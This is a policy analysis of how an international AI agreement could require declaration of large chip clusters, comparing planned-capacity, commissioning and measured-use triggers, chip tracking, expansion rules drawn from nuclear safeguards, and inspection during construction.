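If the cluster were declared by month 1, inspectors would have at least 11 months before the first hall opened. They would also already know about the site at month 16, when the first two halls become a cluster below the threshold but capable of large training runs. The agreement would have to settle separately whether inspectors could monitor those runs.

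The company could delay the declaration by approving one hall at a time. With only two halls approved, its planned capacity would be 50,000 chips, and the state would have nothing to declare. But the third hall opens at month 18, and if it takes nine months to build, like the first, work must begin by month 9. The company would then have to commit to 75,000 chips, nine months before that many were on the site. A rule that counted power supply would require the declaration earlier, at month 2, if the company had signed a contract then for enough electricity for all four halls.

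## Should a cluster be declared when it is commissioned, or by its measured peak use?

Declaring clusters at commissioning, or once measured use passes the threshold, keeps the register from filling with projects that shrink, move or never happen. But both triggers take effect much later than a planned-capacity rule. Campus A, the hypothetical four-hall site, is declarable at month 0 under a planned-capacity rule. Under the other two, it becomes declarable somewhere between month 18 and month 25, or never under one measure of use.

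### Five events that could count as commissioning

Builders use "commissioning" for a stage of work that can take months, so a treaty has to name one event within it. The table lists five candidates in roughly the order they usually occur.

| Event | Record it leaves | Weakness as a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Chips delivered | Invoices, shipping papers and serial numbers | Chips arrive in many shipments and can leave again |
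| Power on | Meter readings, fuel purchases, heat visible from above | Builders also draw power to test empty halls |
| Network joined | Cable plans and switch settings | Outsiders cannot see it |
| Acceptance test passed | A report that supplier and buyer both sign | The two can postpone signing |
| First large job run | Logs of the software that assigns jobs to chips | The work has already begun |

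Delivery leaves the best evidence, because the seller and the carrier keep their own copies of the delivery records. A utility's meter readings are also independent of the operator, but Colossus 2 ran without any power from the local utility. Normally, only the operator holds the network settings and job logs, and it could alter them before an inspector arrived.

A power reading is also hard to interpret. NVIDIA lists a maximum of 700 watts for the standard H100, so the 25,000 chips in one hall of Campus A would draw up to 17.5 megawatts, before cooling and networking. But a builder testing the electrical supply with an artificial load could draw the same amount of power in a hall with no chips.

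The acceptance test is the easiest event to delay. The supplier and buyer may argue for weeks over a few faulty racks while the rest of the hall works. An operator that wanted to put off a declaration could leave the acceptance report unsigned and describe its first training run as a burn-in test.

The choice among these events can shift the declaration by months. At Abilene, a rule based on delivery would have given inspectors up to three months' more warning than one based on the first large job, depending on how quickly the deliveries passed the threshold. To prevent arguments about which event happened when, an agreement could require a declaration as soon as either the number of chips on a site or the number used by any job exceeds the threshold.

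Under a rule based on delivery, a company could still keep 100,000 chips in several ordinary warehouses, each holding fewer than the threshold, and move them into a finished hall within days. Counting chips site by site would reveal the cluster only once the chips reached the hall. To detect it earlier, the inspectorate would have to know where the chips were being stored.

### A treaty draft that follows the chips

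The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues closes much of this gap by applying its duties to chips instead of buildings. Under Article VI, the Coalition Technical Body, the draft's inspectorate, coordinates monitoring of new AI chips from the factory until their installation in a declared cluster. The monitoring covers processor and memory manufacture, testing, packaging, assembly, sale and transfer. If the inspectorate cannot track a factory's output, the factory has to stop making AI chips.

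Article V requires a state to give at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, including one within its own borders. The inspectorate must approve the transfer before it goes ahead, and inspectors may watch it. The article also requires each state to keep a register of its clusters, which it first submits within 120 days after the agreement takes effect and then updates at least every 90 days. The register gives the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them.

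Suppose 25,000 H100s are on their way to Campus A's first hall. The inspectorate has known about the chips since they were at the factory, hears about the shipment two weeks ahead, and can send someone to count the crates. The next register should show 25,000 more chips at Campus A. If it shows only 24,000 more, the inspectorate can ask about the missing 1,000 by serial number.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for data centers, because secret data centers may be hard to find and better methods of distributed training will let many separate sites work as one. Chips are also closer to what an agreement is meant to control, and they come from a narrow supply chain. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the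 most advanced processors.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, six include tracking of chip production, and five include reports on how much computing power is used.

Tracking works much better for new chips than for those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, but had located the sites of only 15% of them. Governments could surely locate more, since Epoch AI was looking only for large sites with public evidence, but finding the building a chip is in would still be much harder than finding out who bought it.

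Scher and colleagues also think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The low end would fill Campus A. Smuggled chips would enter the system only if their owners declared them or someone found them.

Article V of the draft gives states 120 days to find and register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. But by the estimates in an appendix, the search would take one day for clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents, ten days for those above 1,000, 100 days for those above 100, and two years for the rest. If the appendix is right, many states would miss the deadline for their smallest clusters even if they acted in good faith.

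The transfer rule has a different fault, because it sets no minimum size. Read literally, it would require a technician to wait two weeks and get the inspectorate's approval before moving one replacement chip across town. A large site would also have to file many notices as racks arrived, unless one notice could cover a whole delivery schedule. The inspectorate could exempt small transfers under its power to revise the details, but it would then have to watch for large transfers split into small ones.

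Inspectors could check some deliveries without traveling. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which is mainly about enforcing American export controls, describes live video tours in which an auditor tells the staff where to point the camera. It rates this method as relatively established but relatively invasive. It also describes a newer, less invasive method that measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a trusted server. If the answer comes back through optical fiber within a millisecond, the chip must be within about 60 miles of the server.

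That is accurate enough to show that a chip has not been moved to another continent, but not to show which hall it is in. The method also depends on a secret key inside the chip, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

### Does the draft cover a site before its chips arrive?

The draft does not require a state to declare a site that has no chips. Article V requires clusters to be in declared facilities, so a state must declare a building by the time its 17th H100 arrives, but not before. The register lists clusters, so an empty hall has no entry. The draft's definition of "AI hardware" includes power supplies and cooling equipment, but the notice rule applies only to chips.

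Two other provisions could apply indirectly to a hall that has no chips yet. The inspectorate could refuse to approve a transfer of chips to an undeclared site, which gives the state a reason to declare the site at least 14 days before the first chips are shipped there. A state could also request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspicious site, and the host must give access within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. But the draft allows such a visit only on credible information about dangerous AI activities, and its list of those activities does not include construction. The United States and China must also both agree to the visit.

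A state could therefore build a hall for 100,000 chips, with all its power and cooling, and leave it undeclared without breaking the agreement. Iraq's unfinished plants were in much the same position under the old nuclear rule. The omission is easier to justify in the draft than it was in the old rule, because an empty hall is harmless as long as the inspectorate controls every chip that could go into it. That justification fails if a state has a hidden stock of chips, which is also when early notice of a large hall would be most useful.

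The draft could easily add a site declaration by requiring states to report any building whose power and cooling could support more than, say, 10,000 H100-equivalents. The threshold for buildings would need to be much higher than the draft's 16-chip threshold, because an ordinary office has enough electricity for 16 H100s.

### The case for commissioning, and its cost

If a cluster is declared when it is commissioned, an inspector can check the declaration by comparing the installed chips with a list of serial numbers, which isn't possible for a plan. A state also can't easily blame an inaccurate declaration on a misunderstanding of its plans. The register contains only clusters that exist, and companies reveal less because competitors already know about most large sites by the time the chips arrive.

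Declaring a cluster at commissioning means inspectors start only when it is nearly ready to work. If a state declares Campus A on the day its third hall opens, the other two halls may have been used to train models for months. A satellite photograph of a half-finished hall also wouldn't prove a violation.

Requiring notice before commissioning would recover some of the lost time. But a 180-day notice rule would have the same weakness as the nuclear deadline that the IAEA replaced in 1992, because the state would choose the commissioning date and so control when notice was due. Chip tracking would partly address this. An inspectorate that saw 75,000 chips leave the factory for one customer could ask where they were going, even if the customer had not yet announced an opening date. But it would still have to guess about any site whose owner had not ordered chips.

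### Theoretical, benchmark and sustained speed

Once the chips are in place, the state has to say how fast they are, and there are three honest answers.

- **Theoretical maximum** is the speed the chips would reach if every arithmetic unit were busy all the time. Anyone can calculate it from the manufacturer's figures and the number of chips.
- **Benchmark speed** is what the cluster achieves on a standard task under test conditions. It depends on the task and on how carefully engineers prepare for it.
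- **Sustained speed** is the average over days or weeks of real work, including the time lost to broken parts and restarts.

A cluster of 100,000 H100s might reach 75% of its theoretical maximum in a test and 40% in everyday use. If the threshold is the theoretical maximum of 60,000 H100s, the cluster must be declared based on its own theoretical maximum or its test result, but not based on its everyday use.

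The Chemical Weapons Convention replaces a plant's theoretical capacity with a test result once one is available. For AI clusters, it seems safer to keep the theoretical maximum, because an operator can influence both a benchmark result and measured peak use. NVIDIA describes the H100's power limit as configurable, so an operator could lower the limit before a benchmark, record a lower speed and raise the limit again afterwards. The theoretical maximum changes only when someone adds, removes or replaces chips.

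Even this figure depends on the exact version of the H100, so delivery records need to specify it. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page lists two versions, and the one that plugs into an ordinary server slot reaches only about 76% of the speed of the standard one. If Campus A used these slower cards, the 75,000 in its first three halls would count as only about 57,000 H100-equivalents. The site would then pass the threshold when the fourth hall opened, at month 21 instead of month 18.

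### How the number format changes the total

The H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, though 8-bit numbers are less precise. Developers can use either format for much of their training.

Manufacturers also quote speeds with "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. This doubles the advertised speed but helps only if enough of the model's numbers are zero, in a suitable pattern. NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the H100. According to the Tübingen page, the speed without sparsity is half that, which gives the usual figure of about 990 trillion.

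The table compares 100,000 standard H100s with the Commerce proposal's threshold of 10^20 operations a second.

| Number format | Sparsity | Operations per second | Above 10^20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | Not counted | 9.9 × 10^19 | No, by about 1% |
| 16-bit | Counted | 2.0 × 10^20 | Yes |
| 8-bit | Not counted | 2.0 × 10^20 | Yes |
| 8-bit | Counted | 4.0 × 10^20 | Yes |

The Federal Register text settles part of this by excluding sparsity and counting a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as the industry usually does. Otherwise, a company could have halved its total by counting the pair as one. But the text doesn't specify a number format, so the owner of 100,000 H100s and an official could use different formats, with the owner putting the cluster 1% below the threshold and the official putting it almost 100% above.

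The official would have the better argument, because the threshold is for a "theoretical maximum" and the H100's maximum is its 8-bit speed. A final rule should have specified 8-bit speed, since the choice of number format moves the threshold by more than 50,000 H100s.

The treaty draft avoids the dispute by scoring a chip as its speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. The H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations, and 990 × 16 and 1,980 × 8 both equal 15,840. The draft defines an H100-equivalent by this score, so the cluster is the same size in either format.

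For training runs, the draft instead counts either the total number of operations in the format used or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation therefore counts in full, and a cluster using 8-bit numbers can reach a limit much sooner. Scher and colleagues calculate that 100,000 H100-equivalents could reach the draft's ban at 10^24 operations in about 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours, using 8-bit numbers and a utilization of 50%, which they call realistic but optimistic. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilization, it would take about seven hours.

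### What "measured peak" measures

A rule based on measured peak use still has to specify what to measure and over how long a period, and these choices can determine whether a cluster must be declared.

In a hypothetical month, Campus A runs a job on all 100,000 chips for 5 days. For the other 25 days, it runs a job on 50,000 chips and leaves the rest idle. Chips run at 40% utilization whenever they have work.

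| What the agreement measures | Result in H100-equivalents | Above 60,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the largest single job | 100,000 | Yes |
| Chips at work, averaged over the month | 58,000 | No |
| Operations performed in the busiest 5 days | 40,000 | No |
| Operations performed, averaged over the month | 23,000 | No |

A threshold based on operations performed would almost never apply to this site, because the campus would need 60% utilization, or another 50,000 chips, to reach it. Negotiators would have to set the operations threshold at about 24,000 to cover the same clusters as a capacity threshold of 60,000.

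Using measured peak use would also reward bad engineering. A badly run cluster of 140,000 chips at 40% utilization would count as 56,000 chips and stay undeclared, while a better-run cluster of 110,000 chips at 55% would count as 60,500 and be declarable. Yet the larger cluster has more potential, which its owner could realize by hiring better engineers.

Counting the chips in the largest job avoids these problems, but an operator can stay under the threshold by using fewer chips for longer. A run of 10^26 operations that takes 29 days on 100,000 chips would take about 50 days on 59,000, just under the threshold, so the operator could avoid registration by taking only three weeks longer.

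### The case for measured use

Measured use is the closest indicator of danger, because chips are dangerous only when someone uses them for something dangerous. A campus with 100,000 chips may spend all its time answering users' requests in thousands of small, separate jobs. Another may stand idle because its owner has run out of customers or electricity. A capacity threshold treats both like a site that is training the world's most advanced model. A rule based on the largest job would exempt both, so inspectors would not have to visit them.

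This argument has some merit, but it relies on a cluster's past use to predict its future use. The idle campus could begin a large training run tomorrow. If the agreement's purpose is to give other states time to react, they need to know about the capacity before anyone uses it.

Reports of measured use can only come after the fact, and may come long after. A weekly deadline would shorten the delay, but a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilization can do 2.4 × 10^25 operations in a week.

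Requiring declaration based on measured peak use is also circular. Inspectors can't measure a cluster's use without equipment or staff on the site, and they have no right to put them there until the state declares the cluster. Until then, the only measurements would be the operator's own, so the rule would rely most on the operator's honesty where inspectors couldn't check it.

The two main texts cover clusters by their capacity. They apply limits on use only to individual training runs, and both require notice before the run. The Commerce proposal would have required notice of runs of more than 10^26 operations planned for the next six months. The treaty draft requires a state to report a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations before it starts, along with the code, the data and an estimate of the total operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing.

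### Monitoring inside the site

Measuring use is much more practical once a site has been declared. Article VII of the treaty draft requires states to accept continuous checks of how their clusters are used. These checks could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and rerunning some declared jobs to see whether the results match. If the inspectorate cannot be confident that the operator is using the chips within the rules, the operator must switch them off.

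Scher and Thiergart describe a method they call compute accounting, which combines such evidence. The operator keeps a record of what every chip has done. Inspectors check parts of the record, and the operator then tries to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run.

How complete the record has to be depends on the size of the run it must rule out. An H100 at 40% utilization performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a run of 10^24 operations takes about 700,000 chip-hours. Campus A has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Campus A's operator would have to account for 99% of them to rule out a hidden run of 10^24 operations, but only about 90% to rule out one of 10^25.

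Unexplained chip-hours also add up from month to month. If 10% of Campus A's chip-hours went unexplained every month, an operator could use them to complete a run of 10^26 operations in about ten months. Inspectors would have to carry the unexplained hours forward from one report to the next.

Power readings alone will probably not be enough. They can show that chips are busy, but 100,000 chips working on one model may draw about as much power as 100,000 working on separate tasks. Scher and Thiergart think it would be hard to classify jobs from such outside measurements if a state were trying to deceive inspectors, though temporary access to the code would help. They add that most of the methods they review need years of research before anyone could use them.

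*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting evidence at the link between a data center's clusters and the outside world, so inspectors would have one point to watch instead of thousands of chips. The method supplies raw evidence of how a cluster has been used, but inspectors would still need other checks to establish that the use was allowed. It also requires equipment at the site, so inspectors could not use it to determine whether an undeclared cluster had passed a threshold.

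A simpler check is to compare a company's stated use of its chips with its line of business. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* rates this check as relatively established and not invasive. A small property company with 50,000 H100s would warrant questions. The comparison helps little with a leading AI developer, because its business could explain almost any use of a cluster.

Measured use seems a better basis for deciding how closely inspectors watch a declared cluster than for deciding whether a state must declare it. An agreement could require a declaration for every site above 60,000 H100-equivalents of installed capacity, then reduce inspections at sites where no job had used more than 5,000 chips in the past year. Owners of those sites would get most of the relief that a measured-peak trigger would give them, and inspectors would still know the sites existed.

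### Campus A under each rule

The table applies the triggers to Campus A, with a threshold of 60,000 H100-equivalents. The last column shows how much computing the whole site could have done by the first notice if every hall had run at 40% utilization since it opened. The yearly report is due 90 days after the end of the year, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the first year starts at month 0.

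| Rule | First notice | Operations possible by then |
|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity, with 180 days' notice | Month 12 | 0 |
| Installed capacity, on the day | Month 18 | 2.3 × 10^26 |
| Connected capacity, on the day | Month 22 | 5.6 × 10^26 |
| Largest job, on the day | Month 25 | 8.7 × 10^26 |
| Largest job, in a yearly report | Month 39 | 2.3 × 10^27 |
| Operations performed, at 40% utilization | Never | No limit |

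The largest job passes the threshold in month 25, early in the third year. That year ends at month 36, so the yearly report is not due until month 39. By then the site could have done enough computing for 23 training runs of 10^26 operations each.

With 180 days' notice, inspectors learn of the site as its first hall opens, before it has done any work. This depends on the company accurately forecasting when its third hall will open. If the company says in month 12 that the third hall will not open until month 20, the notice is not due until month 14. It could then open the hall in month 18 and say the contractor finished early. A rule that forbade the hall to open until 180 days after the notice would remove the incentive to give notice late, because doing so would delay the company's own project.

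The gap between the installed and connected dates could be shorter than the planned four months. The site already holds 75,000 chips at month 18, and only the operator's schedule keeps them in separate clusters until month 22. The operator could join the three halls sooner without any new deliveries for inspectors to notice.

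## When does an expansion or a change of network call for a new declaration?

Paragraph 45 of INFCIRC/153, the model nuclear safeguards agreement, requires a state to tell the IAEA about any change to a declared plant that is relevant to safeguards. The state must do so "sufficiently in advance for the safeguards procedures to be adjusted when necessary."

If the operator of a nuclear fuel store wants to add a second loading door, the state has to report the plan in time for inspectors to install another camera, because their current one covers only the existing door. The state doesn't have to report a repainting, because the inspectors wouldn't need to adjust anything. The paragraph gives no percentage or number of days.

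The same test can show whether a change to a cluster is material, meaning large enough to require a new declaration. Joining two clusters of 50,000 H100s cuts the time for a training run of 10^26 operations from about 58 days to 29. Inspectors who visit every 45 days would find the longer run in progress but could miss the shorter one. Joining the clusters is therefore a material change, because inspectors would have to visit more often.

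The weakness of this test is that the state applies it first. If an operator decides that a change is irrelevant, inspectors may never hear of it and so have no chance to disagree. A list of changes that always require a new declaration would leave less to the operator's judgment.

INFCIRC/153 also requires a state to report without delay if a plant's containment has unexpectedly changed in a way that could let someone remove nuclear material. An AI agreement could require an equally prompt report if, for example, a repair accidentally connected two networks that the state had declared as separate.

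### Britain's list of changes

In August 2025, the UK government sought comment on a draft list of this kind for its nuclear plants. The draft *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit and Fees) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* introduced the term "repurposed facility" for a plant where a design change alters its purpose, its type, the category of nuclear material in it, its design capacity or its maximum inventory.

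The operator of such a plant would have had to make three declarations to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the British regulator:

1. preliminary information, as soon as it decided to make the change
2. the final design, at least 200 days before work started
3. the plant as built, at least 200 days before it first received nuclear material

For any other change to the design information, the draft cut the operator's deadline from 30 days to 15.

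Twelve organizations commented on this part of the draft. Five accepted the 15 days, but others said that their internal approvals took longer and that some changes came up at short notice. Several asked what "repurposing" meant and worried that failing to declare it would be a criminal offense. The UK government replied in April with *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019 and the Nuclear Safeguards (Fees) Regulations* (2026). It narrowed the definition of repurposing to a change in the type of facility, such as a fuel factory that becomes a store, and extended the 15 days to 23. It kept the offense but said that the regulator would prosecute only as a last resort.

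The regulations, Statutory Instrument 2026 No. 835, took effect on July 10, 2026, according to ONR's *Technical Assessment Guide*. ONR's *New guidance helps operators meet updated nuclear safeguards duties* (2026) lists facility changes and repurposing among the new duties.

| Change to a fuel factory | 2025 draft | Law since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes a store | At the decision, 200 days before work, and as built | The same |
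| It doubles its design capacity | At the decision, 200 days before work, and as built | Within 23 days after completion |
| It moves equipment, with no effect on capacity | Within 15 days | Within 23 days after completion |

The second row matters most for AI, because a cluster that doubles in size is still the same type of facility. Under a rule modeled on current law, inspectors might not learn of the expansion until three weeks after it was finished. The version the government dropped is a better starting point for clusters.

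The wording of the narrower rule is also unsettled. ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)* refers to a change of "type or purpose", but the government's response mentions only type. In an AI agreement, including "purpose" could cover a cluster that switches from answering users' requests to training models, but the rule would still not cover a cluster that only grows.

The draft set no minimum size for a change in capacity, so, read literally, it would have required 200 days' notice for a 1% increase. It also counted the last 200 days back from the first arrival of nuclear material, which makes little sense for a plant that already has some. If an AI agreement copied both periods, an operator replacing the chips in a hall might have to wait at least 400 days, more than three times as long as xAI took to build Colossus 1.

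The paperwork seems cheap. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, one member put the cost of all the amendments to business at about £200,000 to £300,000, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit and Fees) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026). A company with billions invested in chips would lose far more money waiting than filling in the forms.

The reason for the 23-day deadline also came up in the debate. Britain must report design changes to the IAEA within 30 days, and the old rules gave operators all 30. An operator could report on the last day, which left ONR no time to check the information. The government first proposed to split the period in half, then settled on 23 days for operators and seven for ONR. Negotiators of an AI agreement would need to divide the reporting period between companies and governments in a similar way.

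### A similar list for clusters

The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues has no separate rule for changes to a cluster. Its notice rule applies only when chips move, so if an operator changed the network links without moving any chips, it could take up to three months for the change to appear in the next register. Inspectors at the site would probably notice sooner.

The table adapts the five changes in Britain's 2025 draft to clusters. The equivalents are invented.

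| Change in a nuclear plant | Equivalent in a cluster | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Main use | A site that answers users' requests starts to train models |
| Type | Kind of site | A warehouse for spare chips becomes a working data center |
| Category of material | Generation of chip | Newer chips replace H100s |
| Design capacity | Connected capacity | The operator joins two halls |
| Maximum inventory | Number of chips the site can power and cool | A new substation allows half as many chips again |

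The rule needs a minimum for changes in size, or every new rack would require a declaration. An agreement might set the minimum at 10% and require 30 days' notice, though both figures are guesses. A better notice period, suggested in paragraph 45, would be the time inspectors need to move their equipment and reschedule their visits.

### Growth of 9% a quarter

If a 10% rule compares each expansion only with the previous size of the site, an operator could expand it by 9% every quarter without ever making a new declaration. After four quarters, the site would be about 41% larger (1.09⁴ ≈ 1.41).

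The solution is to add up all changes since the last declaration. The example in the table is a site that the state has declared at 100,000 H100-equivalents.

| Quarter | Capacity | Growth in the quarter | Growth since last declaration | New declaration? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109,000 | 9% | 9% | No |
| 2 | 119,000 | 9% | 19% | Yes |
| 3 | 130,000 | 9% | 9% | No |
| 4 | 141,000 | 9% | 19% | Yes |

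With cumulative counting, the state makes two declarations a year, each 30 days before the expansion that would take the site's total growth past 10%. Recovery from a temporary loss like the one at Colossus 1 does not call for a new declaration, because the site is only returning to its declared size.

A percentage threshold can miss large expansions at the largest sites. The Abilene campus has about a million H100-equivalents, so it could add a cluster of almost 100,000 without reaching 10%. The rule could require a new declaration when an expansion adds 10% or 25,000 H100-equivalents, whichever is smaller.

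But a fixed limit would produce a lot of paperwork at a fast-growing site. SpaceX's largest site has doubled about every seven months, which is roughly 10% a month. At the current size of Colossus 2, that growth would add about 150,000 H100-equivalents a month and require six declarations. A more practical rule would have the state declare a schedule of expansions for the coming year, much as it declares yearly production plans under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The state would then need to make a new declaration only if an expansion came early or was larger than planned.

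An operator could abuse such a schedule by listing halls it doesn't intend to build, so that other growth would later fit under the declared total. Declaring each phase as built, as in the last of the three declarations in the British rules, would correct the total. ONR's assessment guide also recommends that operators review their design information periodically, even when they know of no change. A yearly review of a cluster would catch small additions that nobody had totalled.

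### Newer chips in the same hall

An operator can also make a cluster faster without adding chips, by replacing existing ones with faster models. Each chip in NVIDIA's GB200 racks has a published 16-bit speed of about 2,500 trillion operations a second, not counting sparsity. That is about 2.5 times the speed of an H100, as with the newer chips at Colossus 1.

Suppose the operator of Campus A, the invented site with four halls of 25,000 H100s each, replaces all the chips in one hall. The newer chips need about 50% more power, so the outcome depends on whether the operator can get more electricity.

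| Campus A | Number of chips | H100-equivalents | Change in capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 100,000 | 100,000 | – |
| One hall refitted, with more power | 100,000 | 138,000 | +38% |
| One hall refitted, with the same power | 92,000 | 118,000 | +18% |

In the last row, the campus has 8% fewer chips but 18% more computing capacity. Under an agreement that counted chips, this would be a reduction. An agreement that counted H100-equivalents would require a new declaration in both cases, long before the hall was finished. Each swap adds about 1.5 H100-equivalents, so the campus's capacity will have grown by 10% after about 6,500 swaps, with a quarter of the hall converted.

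Even replacing one version of the H100 with another can be a material change. If an operator replaced a hall of the slower cards, which plug into ordinary server slots, with the same number of standard H100s, the hall's capacity would rise by 32%, but an inventory that listed only "H100" would not show the change.

Inspectors would have a good chance of noticing such swaps if they tracked chips from the factory, as they would under the treaty draft, because the new chips would need approval before anyone moved them. Without tracking, inspectors would depend on the operator's declaration or a visit, since the building may look the same from outside.

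### Joining the halls of Campus A

When the operator of Campus A connects its two clusters at month 22, connected capacity doubles to 100,000 H100-equivalents, but a rule based on installed capacity would not require a new declaration. The table shows when inspectors would learn of the connection under several rules, assuming the work takes only a few days.

| Rule | Latest date for notice |
|---|---|
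| Britain's 2025 draft, 200 days before work | Month 15 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 180 days (nerve-agent facilities) | Month 16 |
| Invented cluster rule, 30 days | Month 21 |
| British law in force, 23 days after completion | Month 23 |
| Treaty draft's register, every 90 days | Month 25 |

At month 15, the last two halls have not opened, and the operator may not yet know when it will connect the halls. If it waits until month 25 to declare the change, the joined cluster could already have completed three training runs of 10^26 operations. Requiring notice 30 days before the halls are connected avoids both problems, if inspectors can prepare that quickly.

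Joining the two clusters lets the operator run a single job faster, but it doesn't change how many operations the 100,000 chips can do in a month. If inspectors already watch both clusters continuously, they may have little to adjust, and notice of the join is less urgent than notice of new chips. Inspectors who rely on occasional visits need to know beforehand.

### Networks that software rearranges

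Operators cannot give thirty days' notice of each change when software can rearrange a network within minutes, or within milliseconds using optical switches like Google's. An operator may not know in the morning which arrangement it will need that afternoon.

A rule could require the state to declare every arrangement, but if Campus A's operator changed the arrangement ten times a day, the state would have to make 3,650 declarations a year. It could not avoid this by listing all the possible arrangements in advance. One of Google's fourth-generation machines has 64 blocks of 64 chips, and 64 blocks can be divided into about 1.7 million combinations of group sizes, although the hardware may not support all of them.

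The state could instead declare only the largest arrangement that the installed hardware allows. If the cables and switches at Campus A could join all four halls, the state would declare a cluster of 100,000 even while the operator ran the halls separately. The declaration would stay valid until someone changed the hardware.

| | Declare each arrangement | Declare the largest possible arrangement |
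|---|---|---|
| Operator's paperwork | Up to thousands of filings a year | One filing when chips, cables or switches change |
| Operator's other costs | Reveals the size and timing of its jobs | Faces inspections for a large cluster that it may never use as one |
| Inspectors' work | Checking settings that may change within minutes | Mapping the possible links, then looking for new ones |
| What inspectors learn | How the chips are linked now | How large a single job could become |

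The largest possible arrangement is the better basis for a declaration. Inspectors can check cables and switches on a visit, but the operator can change software settings back after the inspectors leave. This basis also follows nuclear practice, which separates a plant's capacity from its use. In the questionnaire for fuel factories in Britain's 2025 draft, operators give the design capacity in tonnes a year and, separately, the amount they expect to process. A cluster declaration could likewise give the largest possible arrangement and the expected use. Inspectors could then examine a log of the actual arrangements instead of requiring notice of each one.

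Deciding what the hardware "allows" is difficult. Any two halls can be joined with enough new cable, so the definition has to exclude equipment the operator has not installed. But if it excludes too much, an operator could leave one short cable unplugged between two halls and declare them separate clusters.

The notice period could determine which changes call for a new declaration. If an agreement requires 30 days' notice of a new link, the declaration should already include any arrangement the operator could set up in less than 30 days. It would therefore count an unplugged cable as a link. If a fiber route still needed two months of digging, the declaration would leave it out, and the state would announce it before the work was finished.

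Some operators could fairly object to this rule. A company that always runs Campus A as two clusters of 50,000, each below the invented threshold of 60,000 for connected capacity, would face inspections only because its switches could join them. The company could remove the cables between the two clusters and let inspectors seal the empty ports, as the IAEA seals containers of nuclear material. The campus would then count as two smaller clusters, but the company would have to give notice before breaking the seals. The treaty draft contains another possible solution, since its inspectorate may restrict the bandwidth between chips. A limit that inspectors could verify would reduce the largest possible arrangement while leaving the cables in place.

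### Links between distant sites

The same choice arises when an operator links two campuses. Suppose a company owns two sites, B and C, with 40,000 H100-equivalents each. Neither exceeds the 60,000 threshold, but together they have 80,000.

If the state had to declare each job that B and C ran together, the company would have to schedule those jobs around the notice period. Inspectors would find the jobs hard to confirm, because the link also carries ordinary traffic. If the state instead declared the largest possible arrangement, B and C would count as a cluster of 80,000 from the day a fast enough link opened. One declaration would be enough, but the company might face inspections at two sites that never train anything together.

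The largest arrangement is more likely to overstate capacity for distant sites than for neighboring halls, as SpaceX's trouble linking Colossus 1 to other campuses suggests. To allow for this, a declaration could give the capacity of each site alone and of the linked group.

The link speed needed depends on the training method. Suppose B and C train a trillion-parameter model, and each site sends the other a 16-bit number for every parameter whenever they exchange results. Each exchange then requires sending 16 trillion bits in each direction.

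| Speed of the link | Time for one exchange |
|---|---|
| 25 gigabits a second (limit in the treaty draft) | 11 minutes |
| 300 gigabits a second (limit in the Commerce proposal) | 53 seconds |
| 10,000 gigabits a second | 1.6 seconds |

Sites that have to exchange results every few seconds need the fastest of these links, while sites that can work separately for several hours at a time may manage with even the slowest. Any limit on link speed could therefore become too high as methods of distributed training improve. The treaty draft lets the inspectorate propose new technical definitions, which the United States or China can veto.

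Links are also harder to inspect than halls. A telecommunications company may own part of the route, and technicians can often make an existing fiber carry more data without digging, by replacing the equipment at its ends. If B and C were in different countries, neither government could describe the whole cluster alone. The treaty draft already requires the sending and receiving states to coordinate when chips cross a border, and an agreement could require the same coordination for a new link.

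Any threshold also gives operators a reason to divide their chips among smaller sites or separate networks. The treaty draft forbids states from breaking up or reassigning clusters to escape its rules, but inspectors would have to prove that this was an operator's motive. A lower threshold for registration would avoid the need to prove motive. If states had to register every site above 10,000 H100-equivalents, with its owner, users and outside links, inspectors could see that B and C belonged to the same company and add them together, even if nobody had declared a link between them.

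## What can inspectors check while a data center is being built?

During construction, inspectors can compare a data center with its declared design and photograph the ducts, pipes and rooms that finished floors and walls will hide. The IAEA does the same at nuclear plants and calls it design information verification, or DIV. These checks work only at sites inspectors know about, and even a thorough one cannot show what the data center's chips will later compute.

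### How the IAEA checks a design

The process starts with the IAEA's *Design Information Questionnaire*, a form with different versions for different types of plant. The version for critical assemblies (research installations that sustain a nuclear chain reaction at very low power) has 46 questions. The first 12 would suit almost any industrial building, and cover its name, location, owner, operator, purpose, construction dates, working hours and layout, with maps of the surroundings. Later questions cover the maximum power, the nuclear material, its routes through the building, and any features that would help inspectors place cameras and seals. The operator attaches drawings to many of the answers.

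The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which collects the form from American operators, estimates that it takes 360 hours to complete. That is close to the 330 hours a year that each company might have spent on reports under the Commerce Department's proposal for AI clusters.

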